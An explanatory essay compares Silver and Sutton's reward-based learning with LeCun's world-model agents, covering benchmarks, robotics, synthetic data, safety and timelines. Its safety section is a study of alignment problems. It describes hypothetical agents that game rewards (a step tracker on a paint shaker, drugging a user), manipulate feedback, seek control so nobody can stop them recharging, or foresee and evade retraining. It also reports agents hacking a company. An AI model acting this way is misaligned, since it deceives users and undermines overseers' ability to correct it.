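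Across their benchmarks, Yue and colleagues found that the RL-trained models did better with one try, but the pretrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 tries. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the pretrained models' results. When the researchers read a pretrained model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school maths problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

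Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from worked solutions written by a stronger model. The distilled model beat the pretrained one no matter how many tries each was given. They conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current RL mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that RL can reinforce a correct solution only if the model happens to produce one. If each try has a 2% chance of success, eight tries give a 15% chance of at least one correct solution. If the chance is one in 10,000, eight tries give only a 0.08% chance, so the model almost never gets a reward to learn from. The paper's remedy is a curriculum, which generally means starting with problems the model sometimes solves and working up to harder ones. AlphaProof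 used a similar idea when it practiced on variants of the target problem, some of them simpler.

Yue and colleagues don't take their result to be a limit on RL in general. They call for training at larger scale, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment, which is close to what Silver and Sutton propose. AlphaProof is also evidence against a general limit, since its earlier versions didn't catch up with the final one even with extra search. The comparison is loose, because a tree search guided by a network differs from independent attempts.

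The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one is also less clear than the dispute suggests. Suppose a proof needs 30 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of finding the whole proof is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. If RL raises its reliability on each step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but in practice it can now prove something it couldn't before.

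The leading models of late 2026 were trained with both pretraining and RL, and they have proved major open conjectures. A system that combines the two methods can therefore go beyond human knowledge, but we can't infer from these proofs how much each method contributed.

RL's share of training compute wouldn't settle that question either. When Yue and colleagues compared RL algorithms, the model wrote eight answers to each problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long and graded as right or wrong. For each problem, the model could write up to 65,536 tokens and receive at most eight bits of reward. At LeCun's ratio of two words to three tokens, 65,536 tokens is about 44,000 words, and predicting them would give about 144,000 bits at the 3.3 bits per word used earlier. RL could therefore use half of all training compute and still be the cherry by LeCun's count of information. The 30-step proof shows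 why even a small amount of information might matter a great deal.

### Robots that learn by watching

The best evidence for LeCun's approach to action comes from a robot experiment with V-JEPA 2, the video model described earlier. According to the researchers' summary, reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, they pretrained the model on more than a million hours of video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a version that predicts the effects of actions. They ran this version on robot arms in two laboratories. Given a picture of the goal, the arms picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. The researchers had collected no data from those robots and used no reward or task-specific training.

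The ratio fits LeCun's cake analogy well, with over 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data. But the robot data mattered, because ordinary video doesn't show which command to an arm produces which movement. Moving an object to match a picture is also only a small part of clearing a table.

LeCun uses that larger task as evidence against current methods. He notes in his slides that a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without practice. AI systems could already pass the bar exam and prove theorems, yet in September 2025 he was still asking where his domestic robot was. He concludes that machines need world models trained on sensory input. Sutton could explain the same gap by saying that the systems had learned from human writing and had little experience of acting. The gap fits both explanations, and better robots won't show which is right unless we know how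 much of their skill came from watching and how much from acting.

### A world too large to finish learning

In 2026, Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview from that year, they present their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. For example, a health assistant can't learn everything about every future user in advance, and a user whose habits it has learned well may change jobs or have a baby.

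An agent that learns continually also has to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls this "totally curable" and points to the ideas behind his continual backprop algorithm.

The big-world argument also explains why Sutton calls synthetic data, which a model or simulator generates for training, "a big mistake". The Next Web reports that he said any simulation of the physical world is microscopic compared with the world itself, and that nobody can make synthetic data for other people's minds. He also objects that somebody has to decide what to generate, which brings back the human judgement he wants to remove.

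The evidence on synthetic data is mixed. A 2024 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, cited by The Next Web, found that models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output. Work by Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and others found that this doesn't happen if the synthetic data is added to the human data instead of replacing it. AlphaProof's 80 million problems were also synthetic, and they worked because Lean could check every proof exactly. Sutton's objection is much stronger for people and physical systems, where there is no exact checker like Lean.

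If Sutton is right that the world is too large for an agent to model fully, the agent's model will always be partly wrong, and it will keep finding outcomes it didn't predict. LeCun's rule reserves RL for those cases, so the exception could become routine. LeCun can reply that a good representation leaves out details the agent doesn't need to predict. The gas law works without tracking individual molecules, and a robot can clear a table without predicting where every crumb will go. This reply is convincing for those examples, but less so for an assistant that has to predict what a particular person will do.

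### The same verdict on language models for different reasons

Sutton and LeCun both think language models lack most of intelligence. According to The Next Web, Sutton said language accounts for perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Sequoia Capital's summary gives the same figure for language models. In his slides, LeCun tells anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models.

Sutton objects to imitation. He told Patel that a system doesn't learn a model of the world just by copying human speech. He is more positive about systems that test what they produce. The Decoder reports that he credits AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code with true creativity and discovery, because they can check a proof or run a program and keep what works.

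LeCun objects to relying on text as the main source of knowledge, and to generating text one token at a time. He argues that if each token has a probability e of introducing an error the model can't recover from, and these errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, a 5,000-token answer would be correct less than 1% of the time. The formula follows from its assumptions, but they are doubtful for models that can notice a mistake and go back to fix it. Yue and colleagues found long, reflective chains of reasoning even among pretrained models' correct answers, and RL makes correct answers more likely.

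Adding a proof checker to a language model answers much of Sutton's complaint about imitation, but the model has still learned about the world mainly from text, which LeCun objects to. Training a JEPA on video and then freezing it would answer LeCun's complaint about text, but Sutton would still object because the model would have stopped learning.

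## What each view implies for AI goals and AGI timelines

An agent needs a goal whether it learns mostly from reward or mostly by prediction. Silver and Sutton would let the user's feedback keep changing the goal, while LeCun wants designers to make part of it permanent.

### A reward that users can adjust

An agent that maximised a single measured signal, such as steps walked, would be hard to steer towards anything else. Silver and Sutton accept this and sketch a way for each user to set the goal. A neural network would compute the reward from the agent's exchanges with the user and its measurements of the world. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who types "improve my fitness", or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish.

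The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Learning therefore happens on two levels, with the agent maximising the current reward on the lower level and the network changing that reward on the upper level to raise the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

In an example with invented numbers, the health assistant's reward might at first give one point for each beat per minute that the user's resting heart rate falls, one for each extra hour of sleep a night, and one for each extra thousand steps a day.

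| Plan | Fall in heart rate | Extra sleep (hours) | Extra steps (thousands) | First reward | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks late at night | 1 | −1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Three runs a week | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 7.5 |

If the assistant considers only the first two plans, it recommends the walks. A month later, the user reports being exhausted. The network doubles the weight on sleep and cuts the weight on steps to a quarter, and the assistant switches to the runs. The user's feedback has corrected the recommendation without anyone having to write a formula for fitness.

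The paint shaker example comes from Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give RL agents safe goals. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that an agent could have a machine shake the user's step tracker. In the table, this plan scores higher than both honest plans under either set of weights. The user would probably notice, and the network could then ignore steps. But the agent could also raise recorded sleep by drugging the user, and Byrnes expects every such fix to leave another trick available.

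The agent can also influence the feedback. In the example, the user's complaint cuts the assistant's monthly reward from 8 to 4.5. An assistant that planned a year ahead could gain 3.5 points in each of the remaining 11 months by preventing the complaint, perhaps by persuading the user that exhaustion is a sign of progress. An assistant that looked only a month ahead would have no such motive, but it also couldn't recommend something unpleasant whose benefits take six months to appear. Byrnes similarly argues that a goal like "improve my fitness over the next hour" might prevent extreme plans but would give up the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive.

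### Costs and guardrails

Each time it acts, LeCun's agent searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) divides this cost into a task objective, which measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are safety terms that the agent can't change. The guardrails apply to every predicted state, because a plan can end safely and still be dangerous in the middle.

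Suppose a robot has to carry a pot of hot soup to the table while a child is in the kitchen. Its task cost is one point for each second the job takes. Its guardrail adds 1,000 points for each second the world model predicts the pot will spend within a metre of a person.

- Going straight to the table takes 4 seconds, but the pot passes 0.4 metres from the child for one of them. The cost is 4 + 1,000 = 1,004.
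- Going round the counter takes 7 seconds, and the pot never comes within 1.5 metres of the child. The cost is 7.

The guardrail makes the robot go round instead of straight. Because the robot replans after each step, it can respond if the child moves.

But the guardrail applies to predictions. If the world model wrongly predicts that the pot will pass 1.2 metres from the child, going straight has a predicted cost of only 4, and the robot does it even though the guardrail is intact. To handle uncertainty, LeCun lets the agent plan for either the average case or the worst case. Suppose the child is usually well out of the way, but there is a 0.1% chance that they will step close to the pot for a second. The average cost of going straight is then 4 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 5, and a robot planning for the average case still chooses it. The worst-case cost is 1,004, so a robot planning for the worst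 case goes round. Somebody still has to decide which unlikely events count, because some accident is always conceivable and a robot that guarded against all of them would never carry the soup. LeCun's slides list several unsolved problems, including how to prevent bad plans where the world model is uncertain.

### What each side claims about safety

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their agents would increase some risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that don't reason in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also see benefits, since an agent that keeps learning could work around broken hardware, adjust to a pandemic, or notice that it was upsetting people and stop.

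The main safety claim in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is that people can often correct a bad reward in time. The paper adapts a well-known thought experiment in which an AI maximises paperclip production until it has used up the Earth's resources. In the paper's version, people become concerned and the reward changes well before that. The paper compares this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and says that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment between the agent's goals and what people want.

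LeCun is more confident. He says guardrails can make his agents "safe by construction", unlike language models, whose developers rely on fine-tuning to make them safe. Fine-tuning makes bad outputs less likely, whereas LeCun's planner scores the predicted results of every plan before the agent acts. *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's undated summary of one of his talks, reports that he compared the risk to that of aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe.

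The construction guarantees that the agent will count the guardrail costs, but those costs may not capture what people care about. In his 2024 slides, LeCun proposes getting them right through trial and error in sandboxes, which are isolated test environments. He adds that people already know how to design objectives for one another and for superhuman entities, because they do so when they make laws. The comparison is reasonable, but it also shows the difficulty, since people and companies find loopholes in laws and legislators have to keep amending them.

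### The same objection to both designs

Byrnes had made a similar case against LeCun's design two years earlier, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun's position paper suggests building in penalties for states such as pain, hunger (a low battery) and a lack of novelty, along with social drives such as enjoying praise and disliking human pain.

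Byrnes argues that pain, hunger and curiosity would each give the agent a reason to seek control. For example, a robot whose goal is to keep its battery full has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it recharging. LeCun often answers worries about takeover by saying that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Byrnes's argument doesn't assume such a desire, because control is useful for almost any goal.

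The social drives are supposed to counteract this, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to write them. He imagines paying people to rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, then training a network to predict the ratings. If the robot strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin, they might thank it constantly, and the network might give the scene a nearly perfect score. The network could also be badly wrong about scenes unlike any it was trained on, and a planner that searches for the lowest cost will tend to find those errors.

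Byrnes's 2025 critique applies the same reasoning to Silver and Sutton's reward, and adds an objection to its two levels. If every reward the network could choose would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous, a better way of choosing doesn't help. Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He accepts that researchers can usually fix a misbehaving agent by switching it off, changing the reward and retraining it. He thinks this will keep working, and keep making money, until an agent can plan well enough to foresee the fix and avoid it.

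The core objection applies to both designs, because in each a powerful search optimises a formula that only approximates what people want. Silver and Sutton's design allows people to correct a bad reward, but this gives the agent a reason to manipulate whoever makes the correction. LeCun's agent can't alter its guardrails, so it can't repair a bad one, and it may have a reason to stop its designers from repairing it.

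The objection seems to me to be a serious problem for "safe by construction", because that claim requires the costs to be right.

 

LeCun lists learning the cost modules as an unsolved problem in his 2024 slides. This weakens Silver and Sutton's position less, because they claim only that people can often correct mistakes. Byrnes quotes Silver as saying on a DeepMind podcast that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research.

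Neither critique proves that such agents would turn on people. For that to happen, an agent would also have to be capable enough to defeat its overseers, and the errors in its formula would have to matter at that level of ability. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since people are capable and often kind, but he says nobody has found it yet.

### Replies to Byrnes

A reader of the 2023 critique replied that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's representation of a scene, not the raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce one kind of error, but said people would then have to label representations they can't easily read. The representation would also keep changing as the agent learned, while the cost stayed fixed. For example, a guardrail might treat the third number in the representation as the distance to the nearest person. If further training moved that information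 elsewhere, the guardrail would measure something else.

Another reader suggested updating the world model very slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, so that people and safety checks could keep up. This would make guardrails more reliable but give up most of the continual learning that Sutton considers essential. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer reply, proposes changes to LeCun's architecture to address Byrnes's objections.

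One could also try to state the goal in words. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) argues that this won't be possible for future RL agents, because programmers write reward functions in code. But Silver and Sutton's reward comes from a neural network, which could presumably include a language model that judges whether the user would approve. Such a judge would reject the paint shaker if its input showed that the agent was using one. Byrnes replies that with a learned judge, the agent would still cheat, but in a different way. That is plausible for an agent that can hide what it does or find inputs that fool the judge, but a judge that interprets ordinary requests correctly would still rule out many of his examples.

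LeCun's response to recent incidents doesn't answer the objection. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaky sandboxes. The agents didn't have his guardrails, so the incident doesn't test his design. But an agent that breaks into a company while doing what people asked is a good example of a badly specified goal. Leaky sandboxes are also a problem for his plan to refine objectives through sandbox testing.

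### What holds up progress

If Silver and Sutton are right, the bottleneck is experience and the methods for learning from it. They call for better ways to explore the real world, to estimate value when a stream of experience hasn't ended, and to plan over longer periods. Progress would mean an agent that kept improving at a job for months or found strategies its human teachers had undervalued. It would probably be uneven, with rapid gains in mathematics and programming, where results come quickly and cheaply, and slower gains in medicine.

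If LeCun is right, the bottleneck is learning world models from video and other sensory data, then planning with them at several levels of detail. More text or more RL on language models wouldn't remove it. In *World Models*, the slides for an April 2026 lecture, LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to handle new tasks with little or no training, which is why he emphasizes clearing the table and learning to drive.

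The two sides should therefore interpret the same news differently. If a system proves a theorem by trial and error with a proof checker, Silver and Sutton can count that as progress, but it is little evidence of progress on the bottleneck LeCun describes. If a robot clears an unfamiliar table after learning mostly from video, that would be strong evidence of progress on LeCun's view. If the robot first needed years of practice, the result would fit Silver and Sutton's view better.

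Neither view implies a date for AGI. Reward could be enough in principle but require far more trials than anyone can run, and if world models are essential, they could be five or fifty years away.

### Physical experiments as a brake

Silver and Sutton suggest that the need for physical experience may slow AI self-improvement, because an agent that learns from such experience has to wait for the results of its actions. For example, AI might design a drug quickly, but trials in patients would still take time.

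If a laboratory spends four days planning each experiment and six days running it, an AI that could plan instantly would shorten the cycle from ten days to six. Research would go about 1.7 times as fast, however clever the AI is. Running many experiments at once helps, but not when each depends on the result of the one before.

The brake is probably weaker for AI research than for medicine, because many AI experiments run entirely on computers. It should matter more for robots and chip factories. Its strength also depends on how good world models can get. If agents can learn accurate ones by watching, as LeCun hopes, they can replace many physical trials with predictions. If Sutton is right that any simulation is tiny compared with the world, they will have to keep running the trials.

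### What they have predicted

In 2025, Silver and Sutton called the transition to the era of experience "imminent" and said that current technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. They gave no date for AGI. In July 2026, however, Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The two statements are compatible only if "the right algorithms" includes a lot of work that nobody has done yet.

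LeCun has been more specific about dates, though his ranges are wide. In February 2022, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* suggested that training world models could be the main challenge "over the next decades". In March 2024, LeCun expected human-level AI in "years to decades", with cat-level and dog-level AI first. According to an undated Digital Watch summary, he said human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years.

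LeCun rejects the term AGI. In his 2024 slides he states that there is no such thing, and in his April 2026 slides he calls the phrase meaningless because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. His objection is to the word "general", and he also says in the 2026 slides that there is "no question" that machines will eventually surpass humans.

LeCun also expects the change to be gradual. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, says he told an event in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances step by step in many fields, so no AI will suddenly appear and rule humanity. But his theory doesn't imply gradual change. If the lack of a world model holds AI back in many fields, finding a way to learn one could speed up progress in all of them at once.

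### Three companies

All three men now have companies pursuing their approaches. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, in London, aims to build superintelligence through RL. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Kahn (2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and calls this Europe's largest ever seed round. Four of the six cofounders who joined later came from Google DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar shows what RL can do in a game, but it doesn't test the company's plan to reach general intelligence.

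Sutton and Javed came to Oak Lab from Keen Technologies, John Carmack's start-up. Constantin reports that they want their agent to learn in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. This is a demanding target, and Sutton's call for fundamentally new ideas suggests that the lab is doing basic research.

LeCun's AMI Labs raised a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In his April slides, LeCun describes plans to model complex systems such as jet engines, which can have more than a thousand sensors, and a long-term aim of becoming the main provider of intelligent systems. AMI's team has produced substantial research, including V-JEPA 2, though much of it predates the company.
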